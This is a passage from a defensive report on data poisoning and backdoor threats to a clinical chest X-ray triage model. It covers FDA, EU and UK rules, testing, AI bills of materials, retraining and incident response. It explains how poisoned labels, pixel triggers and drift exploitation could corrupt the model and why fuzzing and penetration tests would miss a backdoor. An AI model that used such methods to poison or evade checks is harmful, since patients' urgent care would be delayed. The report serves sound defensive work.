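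This list does not include training data. The best legal argument for covering them relies on the reference to related systems, which the FDA interprets to include systems the manufacturer controls, such as update servers. The triage manufacturer also controls its intake store and training computers, and their output goes straight into the device. But the FDA doesn't name such systems, and the archives of the 20 supplying hospitals are a weaker fit because the manufacturer doesn't run them.

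The FDA explains how to meet these duties in nonbinding guidance. The current version, which replaced one from June 2025, was issued in February 2026. It presents security as part of the agency's new quality management regulation, which also took effect in February 2026 and incorporates ISO 13485, the international standard for quality management at device makers.

The FDA encourages manufacturers to adopt a secure product development framework, a set of processes that reduces the number and severity of vulnerabilities from design to decommissioning. The agency says a main benefit is that the product is more likely to be secure by design. Manufacturers can use the health sector's Joint Security Plan, described in the first section, or IEC 81001-5-1, an international standard for security work during health software development.

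Two of the agency's recommendations are especially useful for clinical models if engineers extend them slightly. The first is that the threat model should assume an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter, drop or replay the data on it. The triage manufacturer could make the same assumption about its data suppliers and treat one of the 20 archives as hostile. Encrypting the link to that archive would then not be enough, so the engineers would have to consider second readings and tests on images from elsewhere.

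The FDA's other recommendation is a multi-patient harm view, which is a diagram and explanation of how an attack could harm many patients at once. Its example is a set of bedside monitors on one network that all restart together. A poisoned triage model could delay care at 200 hospitals with no network connection to one another, because they would all have installed the same parameters. The manufacturer should therefore include both the training set and the network in this view.

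The guidance is less suitable for retraining. When a manufacturer submits a modified device, the documents the FDA recommends depend partly on whether the change could affect security, as a new type of connection could. The agency's examples of changes that are generally unlikely to affect security include "a change to an algorithm without change to architecture/software structure/connectivity". This makes sense for ordinary software, because such a change opens no new route into the device. But the triage manufacturer's quarterly retraining changes only the model's parameters, which are what poisoned images corrupt.

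Reviewers can still ask for more, because the FDA describes the category only in general terms. A manufacturer may not need a new submission if the agency authorised its change plan in advance. In both cases, the manufacturer should record a security check of the new training data, even if the software around the model has not changed.

### Exploitability and probability

Device makers assess ordinary safety risks under ISO 14971, which defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Engineers often split the probability into two parts:

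P(harm) = P₁ × P₂

where P₁ is the probability that a dangerous situation arises and P₂ is the probability that it then leads to harm. For a worn cable or a software bug, past failures can supply both numbers.

The FDA recommends assessing security risk separately from safety risk because nobody can estimate the likelihood of an attack from historical data. Engineers instead judge exploitability, or how easily someone could use a weakness, alongside the severity of the harm to patients. AAMI SW96, a US standard for managing device security risks, sets out how results should pass between the two assessments.

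The same weakness can rank very differently under the two approaches. Suppose the triage model gives a low score to any image with a certain bright mark near the corner, and worn equipment leaves this mark on one image in a million. The 200 customers take 10 million chest X-rays a year, so about 10 would have the mark. If 5% of images are urgent, the weakness would push an urgent patient down the reading list about once every two years. A safety engineer might accept that, since a radiologist still reads the image later.

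An intruder who knew about the mark could add it to every urgent image at one hospital, or 2,500 images a year. The weakness is the same, but the intruder now controls how often it is triggered. The FDA similarly notes that a software bug that appears sporadically in normal use may be tolerable until an attacker finds a way to trigger it continuously.

Scoring exploitability is harder for poisoning than for an ordinary software flaw. In guidance from 2016, the FDA suggested the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a public method for rating flaws. Its third version multiplies four weights:

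exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

AV reflects how remotely someone can attack, AC how simple the attack is, PR what access rights the attacker needs, and UI whether another person has to do something first. For example, an attacker might be able to alter images in a hospital's archive over the network, easily and without anyone's help, and the altered images might then reach the manufacturer. The score would be 3.9, the maximum, if the attacker needed no account, 3.1 if they needed an ordinary staff account, and 2.3 if they needed an administrator's account.

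The score falls because an outsider would have to obtain the account first. But the insiders whom Abtahi and colleagues treat as the main threat already have accounts, so the method gives the lowest score to the person with the most power over the archive. The FDA accepts a worst-case assessment before a device goes on sale, so the manufacturer can correct for this by assuming, for data suppliers, that the attacker already has access.

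Security measures can also create safety risks, so the security and safety assessments have to stay connected. If the triage software rejected every image without a valid signature, an expired certificate on a portable scanner could leave emergency X-rays without a score. The software could handle this safely by moving unscored images to the top of the reading list and alerting the hospital's IT staff.

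### The seven AI risks in the FDA's draft

The agency dealt with trained models more directly in January 2025. The cybersecurity section of the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance, gives seven examples of AI risks that an attacker could cause or worsen:

- data poisoning, by inserting false or altered data;
- model inversion or stealing, by using forged data to infer details of a model or copy it;
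- model evasion, by altering an input so that the model classifies it wrongly;
- data leakage, by gaining access to sensitive training or input data;
- overfitting, by deliberately fitting a model too closely, so that it copes badly with altered patient data;
- model bias, by manipulating training data or exploiting biases that a model already has;
- performance drift, by changing the distribution of the data that a model receives.

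On performance drift, the agency adds that an attacker could "slightly shift the input data over time". This describes the small-step attack in the previous section and is the closest the US has to an official definition of drift exploitation. It includes drift that an attacker causes, but not natural drift that an attacker uses to hide an attack.

The FDA's seven risks overlap because some are attacks and others are results. If a technician relabelled collapsed lungs in elderly women as routine, the manufacturer could record this as data poisoning, model bias or, later, perhaps performance drift. A risk register with three entries for one attack could look thorough while omitting other attacks. It would be clearer to list each attack once, with its possible effects beside it. Overfitting is the oddest entry, since it is normally an accident of training, and the FDA doesn't explain why someone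 able to tamper with training would choose it over a backdoor.

As of early October 2026, the draft is still not final. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on the B-list, for documents the agency would publish if it had the resources. Michelle Tarver, who directs the FDA's device centre, said staff were reviewing comments to issue a final version, according to MedTech Dive. On 1 October 2026, the agency moved it to the top-priority list for the next 12 months, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. The listing is a goal, not a deadline, and the same list includes a document left over from the year before.

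Manufacturers may not be able to wait for the draft to become final. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* reports a dramatic increase in the agency's questions about AI security, including data poisoning, and says they have surprised companies whose products have only a USB port. The law firm sells advice on such questions and gives no figures, so its report is weak evidence of how much practice has changed. The increase is still plausible, because reviewers can ask about a risk under section 524B before the draft is final.

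Regulation of devices built on generative AI is at an earlier stage. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on them, which National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes as neither guidance nor policy. The discussion paper raises an idea relevant to poisoning, which is that monitoring after release may have to cover the foundation model as well as the manufacturer's own version. This would be difficult if the foundation model's developer could change it without telling the manufacturer.

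### The suggested controls and the evidence

The draft also suggests controls for some of these risks. The table compares these controls with the earlier experimental evidence and with what each method is designed to do.

| Control in the FDA's draft | Risk the FDA suggests it for | What it can do about poisoned training data |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication and cryptographic hashes | Poisoning | Shows changes after signing or hashing, but none made before |
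| Data cleansing and anomaly detection | Poisoning | Removes some poison; may miss subtle attacks and discard rare cases |
| Adversarial training | Poisoning and evasion | Little in its usual form |
| Differential privacy | Overfitting, bias and similar attacks with forged data | Limits the influence of a few records, but not usefully that of 250 |
| Secure multi-party computation | Attacks with forged data | Nothing directly, and may hide the poison |
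| Watermarking | Attacks with forged data | Nothing; helps to prove who owns a model |
| Continuous performance monitoring | Attacks with forged data | Can reveal general damage, but rarely a backdoor |
| Strict checks on inputs | Evasion | Nothing; acts only on images that reach the finished model |

Hashes are the best match, because the FDA recommends them for a problem that they do solve. Adversarial training is the most doubtful recommendation. In its usual form, engineers look for the small change δ that would most mislead the model on each training image, and then train the model to withstand it:

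minimise over θ: Σ max L(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ), with the maximum over all δ no larger than ε

This formula assumes that the label yᵢ is right. If an attacker has labelled a collapsed lung "routine", the program searches for small changes that would make the model call the image urgent, and trains the model to keep answering "routine". Engineers can adapt the method by exposing the model to simulated poisoning during training, but that defence depends on how accurately they predict the attack. The FDA also warns that adversarial training can reduce ordinary accuracy and wants manufacturers to explain how they handled that.

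Secure multi-party computation lets several parties train a model together without revealing their data to each other. It would protect patients' privacy at the 20 hospitals, but the manufacturer couldn't open a suspicious image or arrange its own second reading of a sample, even if the images came from a compromised hospital. A manufacturer that uses the technique should have each hospital check its own labels before training, preferably using staff who didn't create them.

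A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model that lets its owner show later that a copy came from them. It does not show whether the training data were sound. A manufacturer can create a watermark by training the model to give preset answers to a few secret inputs. This is technically a backdoor, though it is harmless if those inputs never occur in patient data. A hospital that searched such a model for backdoors might find the watermark and would need the manufacturer to explain it.

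Some of the FDA's most useful advice for protecting against poisoning is in its section on validation rather than the one on cybersecurity. It recommends hiding the test data from the people who develop the model, and breaking down the results by age, sex, race, ethnicity, clinical site and equipment. The FDA recommends these steps to prevent biased studies, but they would also make it harder to corrupt the test and easier to notice an attack on one group of patients. A small attack could still go unnoticed, because the agency doesn't expect each group to have enough patients for a firm statistical conclusion unless the manufacturer makes a specific claim about that group.

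The FDA generally doesn't require a performance monitoring plan in a 510(k) submission, the pathway through which most AI devices reach the market. It may require one for a new type of device or a device in the highest risk class. The triage manufacturer could submit a plan voluntarily. The agency suggests that such plans include checks for missing values, duplicate records and other corruption in incoming data, as well as for changes in patients.

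### What the two minimum tests would find

The draft names two security tests as a minimum. In fuzz testing, a program sends a device large numbers of malformed or unexpected inputs and looks for crashes and other faults. In penetration testing, people try to break in as an attacker would. Both can find serious weaknesses around a model, but neither is likely to reveal a backdoor inside it.

A fuzzer is very unlikely to produce the trigger by chance. Suppose the trigger is a square of 4 × 4 pixels in a fixed corner, and it works whenever all 16 pixels are in the brightest eighth of the range. A random image would contain it with probability

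(1/8)¹⁶ ≈ 1 in 280 trillion

At a million images a day, the manufacturer could expect to wait about 770,000 years for the trigger to appear. Real fuzzers choose inputs more cleverly than this, but mostly to reach unusual parts of the program's code, and the triage model runs the same calculations on every image. Even if the trigger did appear, the device would return a low score as normal, and the fuzzer would report no fault because it has no radiologist's reading to check the score against.

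Penetration testers might discover that a hospital account gives them write access to the manufacturer's intake store. That finding would be valuable because it would show how someone could poison the next version of the model, though not whether someone had already done so.

The manufacturer can get more from both tests by widening their scope. The FDA wants penetration test reports to state the scope, duration and methods, and how independent the testers were, so a reviewer could see whether the testers had looked at the training system. The manufacturer could also give testers a copy of the intake store and let them add 250 images with a trigger of their choice. The engineers would then run their usual checks and train a trial model, and the testers would measure whether the backdoor worked. This would take one extra training run and would test the controls against a known attack, but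 it couldn't prove that the real training set was clean.

### CR515 and its place among the standards

The documents that the FDA formally recognises now also cover poisoning. In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), which writes standards for medical devices, published CR515, *Cybersecurity considerations unique to machine learning*. According to the publisher's description, the report covers only threats specific to machine learning, from data collection to maintenance. Hogan Lovells reports that it lists 15 types of threat, including data and model poisoning, output tampering and compromised libraries. The report adds guidance on machine learning to the risk management process in SW96.

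The FDA's recognition took effect on 19 February 2026. A manufacturer can now declare in a submission that it followed the report, though it doesn't have to. Even so, Eric Henry, a quality consultant, expects manufacturers to have to show that they considered CR515. He told Arnett, the chief editor of 24x7, that he had seen FDA staff cite or copy recognised standards in letters about deficient submissions.

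CR stands for consensus report, which AAMI produces faster than a full standard and with a lower bar for approval. Henry also has the most substantial criticism of CR515. He considers its list of threats valuable but says that the report does not make clear how manufacturers should connect the list to their existing design controls, the procedures that link each requirement for a device to a design decision and a test. Two manufacturers could both claim to have followed CR515 after doing very different amounts of work.

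As a remedy, he suggests organising the security work under IEC 81001-5-1 and bringing in the threats from CR515 where they apply. For the triage model, the engineers would first record data poisoning as a threat to the link with each hospital. They could then require the intake program to reject any image without a valid signature from that hospital. They would test the program with images whose signatures were missing, expired or forged, and keep the results with the design records. An auditor could trace the threat through to its test, but could not check a mere statement that the company had "considered data poisoning".

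Matt Williams, who is in charge of standards at AAMI, told Arnett that the association had no immediate plans to turn CR515 into a full standard, although rapid change in the field might make one necessary. The documents hospitals receive may not mention CR515. Henry advises hospitals to check whether a product's threat model and SBOM cover the same threats, and to ask what assumptions the manufacturer made about the data going into the model.

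### What an AI bill of materials adds

An SBOM for the triage product would list the program that opens image files, the machine-learning library and every other software component, with versions. The FDA also wants to know whether each supplier still maintains its component and when support ends. If someone discovers a flaw in version 4.2 of the image program, the manufacturer and its customers can search their lists and find out within minutes whether they have that version.

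That search would not help with a poisoned dataset, because an ordinary SBOM doesn't list datasets. An AI bill of materials, or AIBOM, also lists the models and data that went into the product. For the triage model, it could list the pretrained model and its developer, the 20 hospital datasets with their dates and hashes, and the source of the labels. It should also record which data went into each version. CycloneDX and SPDX, the two main SBOM formats, already have fields for much of this information.

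Suppose one of the hospitals discovers in September that an intruder had access to its image archive from January to March. With an AIBOM, the manufacturer could see that every version since April was trained on images from that period. It could then list the customers that run those versions and train a replacement without the suspect images. Without an AIBOM, it would have to work out what went into each training run from old files and employees' memories.

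Section 524B requires an SBOM, but the requirement refers only to software components, which don't include training data such as X-rays. A pretrained model is harder to classify because its parameters are data, even though they determine what the software does. The FDA's draft guidance would cover some of this information by recommending that manufacturers describe the size and source of their training and test data in the public summary of a submission. Such a summary might say that the images came from 20 US hospitals. That could help a doctor decide whether the model suits her patients, but an investigator would need to know which hospitals and which months.

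An AIBOM can identify a dataset without recording who was able to change it, and its entry for a foundation model may be of little use if the developer says only that it trained the model on public web pages. An AIBOM is also harder to check for known problems than an SBOM. Manufacturers can automatically compare an SBOM with large public catalogues of known flaws, including the US government's list of flaws that attackers are already using, but no catalogue covers poisoned datasets nearly as well.

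The manufacturer also has to decide who may read the list. Customers have good reasons to ask where a model's data came from, but a public list of the 20 supplying hospitals would show attackers which archives to target, and those hospitals may not want their names published. One compromise is to give the FDA the full AIBOM and customers a version that replaces each hospital's name with a code. If an archive turned out to be compromised, the manufacturer could announce the code without naming the hospital.

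### Adding the model to existing work

Device makers don't need a second security programme for the model, because most of the additions in the next table extend tasks they already perform.

| Existing activity | What it usually covers | What a clinical model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Networks, software suppliers, updates | Image archives, labelling, the retraining loop, and everyone who can write to them |
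| Security risk assessment | Exploitable flaws in software | Insiders who need no flaw because they have legitimate access |
| Multi-patient harm view | Devices that share a network | Hospitals that share a training set |
| Supplier control | Makers of components and software | Hospitals that supply data, annotators, developers of pretrained models |
| Software bill of materials | Programs and libraries | Models, datasets, sources of labels, and the data behind each version |
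| Custody of source code | Backups and version history | Stored copies of training data, settings and parameters for each version |
| Security testing | Fuzzing, code analysis, penetration tests | Trial poisoning of a copy, and tests on images from outside hospitals |
| Safety risk management | Faults and their probability | Wrong scores for one patient group, and failures of the new security controls |
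| Security information for hospitals | Network ports, safe settings, end of support | Expected image types, the reference dataset, and who watches for drift |
| Decommissioning | Removal of patient data from the device | Deletion of model copies, and closure of data suppliers' accounts |

Manufacturers may need to change their thinking most about supplier control. ISO 13485 requires a manufacturer to make sure that what it buys meets its requirements. Images that a hospital shares under a research agreement affect the triage model's behaviour more than many purchased components do, but the manufacturer may not see the hospital as a supplier and may never have audited it. The manufacturer could ask each hospital for the same things it asks of a software vendor, such as a named security contact and prompt notice of any break-in.

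The FDA recommends that manufacturers keep control of their source code throughout a device's life. Rebuilding a version of the triage model also requires the images and training settings that produced its parameters. Custody of all three is mostly a matter of storage. At 10 megabytes an image, a million images take up 10 terabytes. Each quarter the manufacturer would only need to add the new images and a list of which ones it used, so the expense is small compared with the value of being able to investigate an old version.

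### Europe and Britain

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data (data poisoning), attacks on pretrained components (model poisoning), evasion, and attacks on confidentiality. For systems that keep learning after release, providers must also limit the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs.

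Article 15 goes further than section 524B, which doesn't mention training data. But it doesn't specify a test or a permissible amount of poisoned data, so manufacturers will depend on technical standards for the details. Because Article 15 includes the words "where appropriate", a manufacturer might also claim that screening images is inappropriate because it discards rare cases. That claim could be reasonable, given the evidence from current screening methods.

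Medical devices must also meet the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, including information security, and to state the minimum security that a hospital's network needs. The regulation doesn't mention data poisoning. An AI device generally counts as high-risk under the AI Act if device law requires an independent organization, known as a notified body, to assess it. That applies to most diagnostic software, including the triage model. The manufacturer can combine the technical documents for both laws, so a single threat model could serve for both.

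The EU has postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, which the National Law Review published in July 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists separately, including the triage of emergency patients, so a company whose model ranks patients in an emergency department should get legal advice before relying on the extra eight months.

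In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of device law that would also remove medical devices from the products to which Article 15 applies directly. However, the security duties in the Medical Device Regulation already apply, and a model that goes on sale in 2026 may well still be in use in August 2028. A manufacturer that collects images without recording their provenance until then would have trouble adding it later.

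Britain has no equivalent of Article 15. Its device regulations date from 2002 and derive from older European directives, which predate the common use of trained models in hospitals. In January 2025, the government published a voluntary code of practice for AI cybersecurity. The code advises organisations that run AI systems to check their logs for unexpected behaviour and lists drift and data poisoning as possible causes. A hospital could make the code binding on a supplier by including it in a purchasing contract.

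The UK's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, set up a National Commission in September 2025 to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare. The commission made its recommendations in September 2026, but manufacturers' legal duties stay the same until the government or the agency acts on them. For now, a company that sells the triage model in all three markets could build its security file around the FDA's guidance and add the attacks listed in Article 15, because British law does not yet have more specific requirements on poisoning.

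## Retraining, incident response and shared duties after deployment

A security file describes a model on one date, but the triage manufacturer replaces its model every quarter. Each retraining corrects for drift by updating the model to reflect new equipment, patients and guidelines, but it also gives attackers another chance to poison the model. Suppose each of the 20 supplying hospitals has a 2% chance per year (an invented figure) of an intruder who can alter its archive. If the risks are independent, the chance of such an intruder in at least one hospital is 33% within a year and 87% within five years.

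Training a model mainly on recent data gives a recent intruder more influence over it. If the manufacturer trains on all one million images, 1,000 false labels from the latest quarter make up 0.1% of the total. If it trains only on the newest 100,000 images so that the model adapts faster, they make up 1%. This share matters most for attacks without a trigger, where correct labels counteract the false ones.

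It therefore makes sense to choose the smallest change that corrects the drift. For the winter pneumonia outbreak in the first section, engineers could multiply the odds behind each score by 3.4 and leave the model's parameters unchanged. An attacker who falsified the pneumonia rate could then push all the scores up or down, but couldn't single out one group of patients. For new detectors, engineers could adjust the contrast before the images reach the model. If a new guideline changes which findings are urgent, the model has to be retrained on new labels.

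### The predetermined change control plan

A manufacturer that significantly changes an authorised device normally needs a new submission to the FDA. For an AI-enabled device, it can ask the agency to authorise a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends three parts, which the triage manufacturer could fill in as follows:

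- planned modifications: quarterly retraining on newer images from the same 20 hospitals, with no change to the model's structure or purpose;
- a protocol: how the manufacturer will collect the data, retrain the model, test it and release it;
- an impact assessment: what the changes could improve, what they could harm, and how the protocol limits the harm.

The agency issued this version on 18 August 2025, after an earlier one in December 2024 (Data Privacy and Security Insider, *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*, 2025). The nonbinding guidance covers the 510(k) route and the two other main routes to market. It also addresses labelling and quality systems (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The planned changes must be specific, limited and verifiable, according to Mondaq's reprint of Brown and Szewczyk's alert. The manufacturer must also state whether updates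 are automatic or manual, and whether every hospital gets the same version.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, it does not have to review each quarterly version, so the manufacturer is responsible for finding a poisoned one. Most of the security checks belong in the protocol.

| Step in the protocol | Security check | Possible rule for the triage model |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Verified sources | Reject images and labels without a valid signature from a supplying hospital |
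| Testing | Locked test set | Use images from three outside hospitals, which the training engineers cannot open |
| Testing | Comparison with the previous model | Investigate any patient group for which the new version does clearly worse |
| Release | Signed release | Require two people to sign the model file, and have devices refuse unsigned files |
| Release | Staged rollout | Send the new version to 10 hospitals for two weeks before the other 190 |
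| After release | Rollback | Keep earlier versions ready, and practise returning to one |

A change that can't meet the plan's acceptance criteria needs a new submission. If valid signatures are one of those criteria, a version trained on unsigned images falls outside the plan. A manager in a hurry can overrule engineers if the plan says only that they will consider where images came from.

The comparison by patient group is most sensitive when both versions score the same images. Suppose the locked test set contains 400 urgent X-rays of elderly women, of which the old version catches 360 and the new one 340. If these are treated as separate samples, the difference is about two standard errors, which isn't convincing when the manufacturer is checking 20 groups. But suppose the new version missed 30 images that the old one caught and caught 10 that the old one missed. If the versions were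 equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 0.2% of the time.

Comparing each version only with its predecessor would miss a slow decline, as a rolling reference dataset does. A model that lost one percentage point every quarter might pass eight comparisons and end up eight points worse. The manufacturer should therefore also compare each version with the one the FDA originally reviewed.

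A locked test set becomes less representative as patients and equipment change. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026) recommends testing updates on data that reflect current use. The manufacturer can add a new batch of outside images each year and keep the old batches, so that nobody can make a bad version pass by replacing the test set.

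For higher-risk systems, the council also recommends a staged rollout or shadow mode, in which the new version scores images but only the old version's scores affect care. With the rollout in the table, a harmful version would reach about 19,000 X-rays in two weeks instead of 385,000. Neither method is likely to reveal a backdoor unless an image with the trigger arrives.

Rollback also needs protection. If a device accepts any file that the manufacturer has ever signed, an intruder could reinstall an old version with a known fault. The device should accept an older version only with a new signed instruction to roll back to it.

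### Why a software patch does not repair a poisoned model

The harm in a poisoned model lies in its parameters, so a patch can't remove it by replacing a few lines of code, as it can with some software flaws. Patching the server that let the intruder in prevents further tampering but leaves the poisoned parameters in place.

Engineers can't simply subtract the poisoned images' contribution either. Each training step changes the parameters by

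θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η gₜ(θₜ₋₁)

where gₜ is the direction that batch t suggests and η is the step size. That direction depends on θₜ₋₁, which every earlier batch has already affected. If a poisoned image appeared in batch 10, it also slightly changed what the model learned from batch 11 and all later ones. The Health Sector Coordinating Council notes a similar problem with patients who ask a company to delete their data, and warns that removing one person's influence from a trained model may be infeasible.

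The dependable way to repair a poisoned model is to remove the bad data and train again from a clean starting point. Manufacturers often save time by starting each version from the previous version's parameters. If the previous version was poisoned, the new one may still be damaged even after the false images are removed from the training set. A manufacturer that used partition aggregation could retrain only the models whose share of the data included the suspect images.

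### Responding to a suspected attack

The first step is to contain the harm. The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends taking the model out of clinical use, saving its parameters, settings and logs as evidence, and cancelling any accounts an intruder may have used. A technician who installs a replacement before saving the suspect file may destroy the best evidence of what happened.

The hospital can then return to a trusted version, if there is one. The previous version may be compromised even if nobody has complained about it, since an intruder may have been active for months. An older version is more likely to be clean, but patients and equipment may have changed more since it was trained. If the manufacturer can't yet tell when the intrusion began, switching the model off may be safer than guessing which version to restore.

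Next, investigators trace which hospital the affected data came from, who changed them, and which model versions were trained on them. An AI bill of materials can identify the versions, and archive logs may identify who made the changes. Retraining before this is done could introduce the same poisoned data into the replacement model.

Before a model returns to service, the council requires the organisation to find and fix the cause of the incident, and to test the model against its original benchmarks and data from the period of the incident. Clinicians must also assess whether patients need follow-up. This step is easy to forget, but a new model does not help a patient whose diagnosis was delayed in May. For the triage model, staff can search radiologists' reports for urgent findings on X-rays that the model scored low. A hospital that let a model clear X-rays without a radiologist would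 have no such reports and would have to read the images again.

The FDA has separate reporting rules for injuries and for corrections. Besides filing the adverse-event reports described earlier, manufacturers must report a correction or removal that they make to reduce a risk to health, generally within 10 working days of starting it. Withdrawing a poisoned model version would probably count, even if no patient was hurt. Hospitals' duties include reporting device-related deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer.

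### Working without the model

When the triage model is off, radiologists go back to reading X-rays in the order they arrive, except those the requesting doctor marks as urgent. If a radiologist spends three minutes on each image, a patient behind 40 routine images would wait two hours. The hospital can shorten this wait by having emergency and intensive-care images read first and by calling in another radiologist. Patients who use an insulin app might follow a written dosing plan while it is off, and doctors who use a note-writing program would type their own notes.

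The Health Sector Coordinating Council wants hospitals to write down such a procedure for every important clinical model, train the staff who would use it and test it at least once a year. It also asks them to estimate the effect of losing the model for an hour, a day, three days and a week. Recovery from poisoning may take longer than any of these, since the manufacturer has to find the bad data, retrain the model and test it again. A hospital that reduced its radiology staff after buying the model, or whose staff had lost practice at sorting requests, would struggle during an outage of several weeks.

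### The health sector's guides for hospitals

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (April 2026) calls for hospitals to decide first whether they need AI for a task. It also calls for an inventory, because many hospitals don't know all the AI they run. For example, a firmware update can add an AI feature to a device the hospital already owns. The guide sorts systems into four levels of impact and gives AI-driven triage as an example of the second highest.

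It then recommends contract terms that bear directly on poisoned updates:

- notice of updates, for example 30 days for ordinary ones and 72 hours for security patches;
- release notes and a test environment, so that the hospital can try an update before using it on patients;
- the right to delay or reject an update, and help with returning to the previous version;
- compliance with the authorised PCCP, where the device has one.

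A hospital with the right to reject updates can avoid a bad version, but it may also keep running one. If hospitals often rejected updates, the manufacturer might have to monitor four or five versions at once, and some hospitals could refuse an update that corrected a poisoned model. A contract could let hospitals delay ordinary updates freely but require them to either install security corrections promptly or switch the model off.

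In the June governance guide, the Health Sector Coordinating Council suggests a 72-hour limit for telling hospitals about data poisoning, but only where law or contract requires notice. A hospital should therefore write the limit into its contract. For a widely used product, 72 hours is a long time, since the 200 triage customers would take about 82,000 X-rays in that period.

The same guide grades AI systems from level 1, where a person keeps full control, to level 5, where no person oversees the system. At level 2, people must approve the system's actions, and the guide's example is radiology AI that flags anomalies. The triage model seems to fit the example but not the definition, because it reorders the reading list without anyone approving each change. A hospital would do better to treat it as level 3, where the system acts within limits and people supervise.

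The council makes drift detection a shared duty of hospital and supplier, and wants doctors to have an easy way to report outputs they think are wrong. It also provides an incident playbook template with six categories, including data poisoning and model failure. Staff may not know at first which of the two they are facing, so the early steps should be the same for both.

These recommendations come from experienced practitioners, not from trials of whether the measures prevent harm. Ed Gaudet, who helped lead the work on both guides, runs Censinet, a company that sells risk-management software to hospitals. That doesn't justify dismissing the guides, but a hospital can reasonably ask which of their many tasks it needs. Health-ISAC made a similar recommendation in July, when it called for AI-specific checks on suppliers, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Health-ISAC Report Warns Healthcare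 Leaders to Strengthen AI Supply Chain Oversight*.

In *Health Sector Publishes Previews for A.I. Cybersecurity Guidance* (2025), the Health Sector Coordinating Council also promised practical playbooks for AI incidents from its cyber operations stream. There is no sign of them as of early October 2026. ASPR's summary that month didn't mention them, which is fairly good evidence that they haven't been published yet, because ASPR was writing for the playbooks' intended readers. Until they are, hospitals have the template, which lists what to document but leaves them to write the procedures.

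### Who can see what

Neither the manufacturer nor the hospital usually has enough information to recognise a poisoned model alone.

| Evidence | Manufacturer | Hospital that uses the model |
|---|---|---|
| Training images and labels | Yes, except in federated learning | No, apart from any it supplied |
| Differences between versions | Yes | Only what the release notes describe |
| Incoming X-rays and their scores | Only if the hospital shares them | Yes |
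| Confirmed diagnoses | Only if the hospital shares them | Yes, after a delay |
| Logs of the forwarding server | Only if the hospital shares them | Yes |
| Results at other hospitals | Yes, if enough of them report | No |

A hospital might notice that the model has begun to rank some patients too low and that they are waiting longer, while the manufacturer might notice that a label has changed in a remote archive, but neither may know what the other has found. They can share much of the missing information without exchanging images. Each month the hospital could send counts of X-rays, high scores and confirmed urgent findings, divided by age, sex, equipment and model version. Very small counts can identify a patient, so a small hospital may have to combine groups or report less often.

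On 30 September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use, including what data to collect, how to detect drift and what should trigger a response. Comments closed on 1 December. The request created no new duties, and manufacturers still don't have a standard set of measurements to report. The FDA returned to the subject in its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI.

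Someone in the hospital must have the authority to act during an incident. The Health Sector Coordinating Council makes the head of information security accountable for security and the chief medical officer accountable for clinical safety. They could disagree about whether to turn a model off. For the triage model, a sensible rule would let either of them stop it but require both to restart it, because a mistaken stop only returns the reading list to its old order. The rule would be wrong for a model that controls a ventilator, because stopping it suddenly could hurt a patient.

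### The cost to small hospitals and firms

A rural hospital may have one person handling all its computer security and nobody who can test a model. Outside help has also shrunk. In the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), Chris Tyberg, an industry co-chair of its cybersecurity group, writes that the federal government scaled back some cyber programmes and reduced CISA's resources in 2025.

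The council recommends matching the work to the hospital. Its minimum for small hospitals includes an inventory, a 15-question supplier questionnaire, basic contract clauses, staff training, an incident playbook with an off switch, and monitoring with the supplier's help. An existing committee can handle oversight. But the same guide says that high-risk systems such as clinical diagnostics need to reach the fourth of five maturity levels before deployment, with governance built into routine processes and results tracked regularly. Few small hospitals could meet that standard, and the guide doesn't explain how it fits with the shorter list.

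The manufacturer can do most of the expensive work once for all its customers. If outside test images, monitoring and secure storage cost $600,000 a year, that would be $3,000 for each of 200 customers. Pooled monitoring is also better for a small hospital, which may see too few urgent cases to detect a decline in its own results. But the hospital still needs the right contract, and it has little bargaining power. The Health Sector Coordinating Council acknowledges that some suppliers insist on one-sided terms. Hospitals that buy through a group could negotiate the clauses together.

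For a new company with 10 customers, the same security work would cost $60,000 per hospital. This is a serious objection, because such costs could leave the market to a few large firms and make more hospitals depend on the same models. Some of the work would cost less for a smaller firm, and some controls are cheap for a firm of any size. For example, two radiologists can each review 3,000 test images in a combined 100 hours if they spend one minute per image. Small firms could also pay an independent organisation to keep a shared test set, although its images and labels would then need especially good protection.

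Security checks that delay an update by three months also carry a risk, because patients spend those months with a model that may have drifted. A hospital that gives up on AI loses whatever benefit the model had. So small organisations should start with the measures that limit harm most cheaply: signed files, a stored earlier version of the model, a staged rollout and a practised way to work without the model. A hospital that can't prepare its staff to work without the model probably shouldn't buy it.

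### A suspicious update, from first alarm to restored service

On 6 July the triage manufacturer releases version 14 to 10 hospitals, while version 13 keeps scoring the same images in the background. Version 14 has passed its tests, although one result was slightly worse. The locked test set has only 20 urgent bedside X-rays, taken with a portable machine. Version 13 caught 18 of them and version 14 caught 14. The new version missed five that the old one caught and caught one that the old one missed. Two equally good versions would differ at least that much by chance about 22% of the time.

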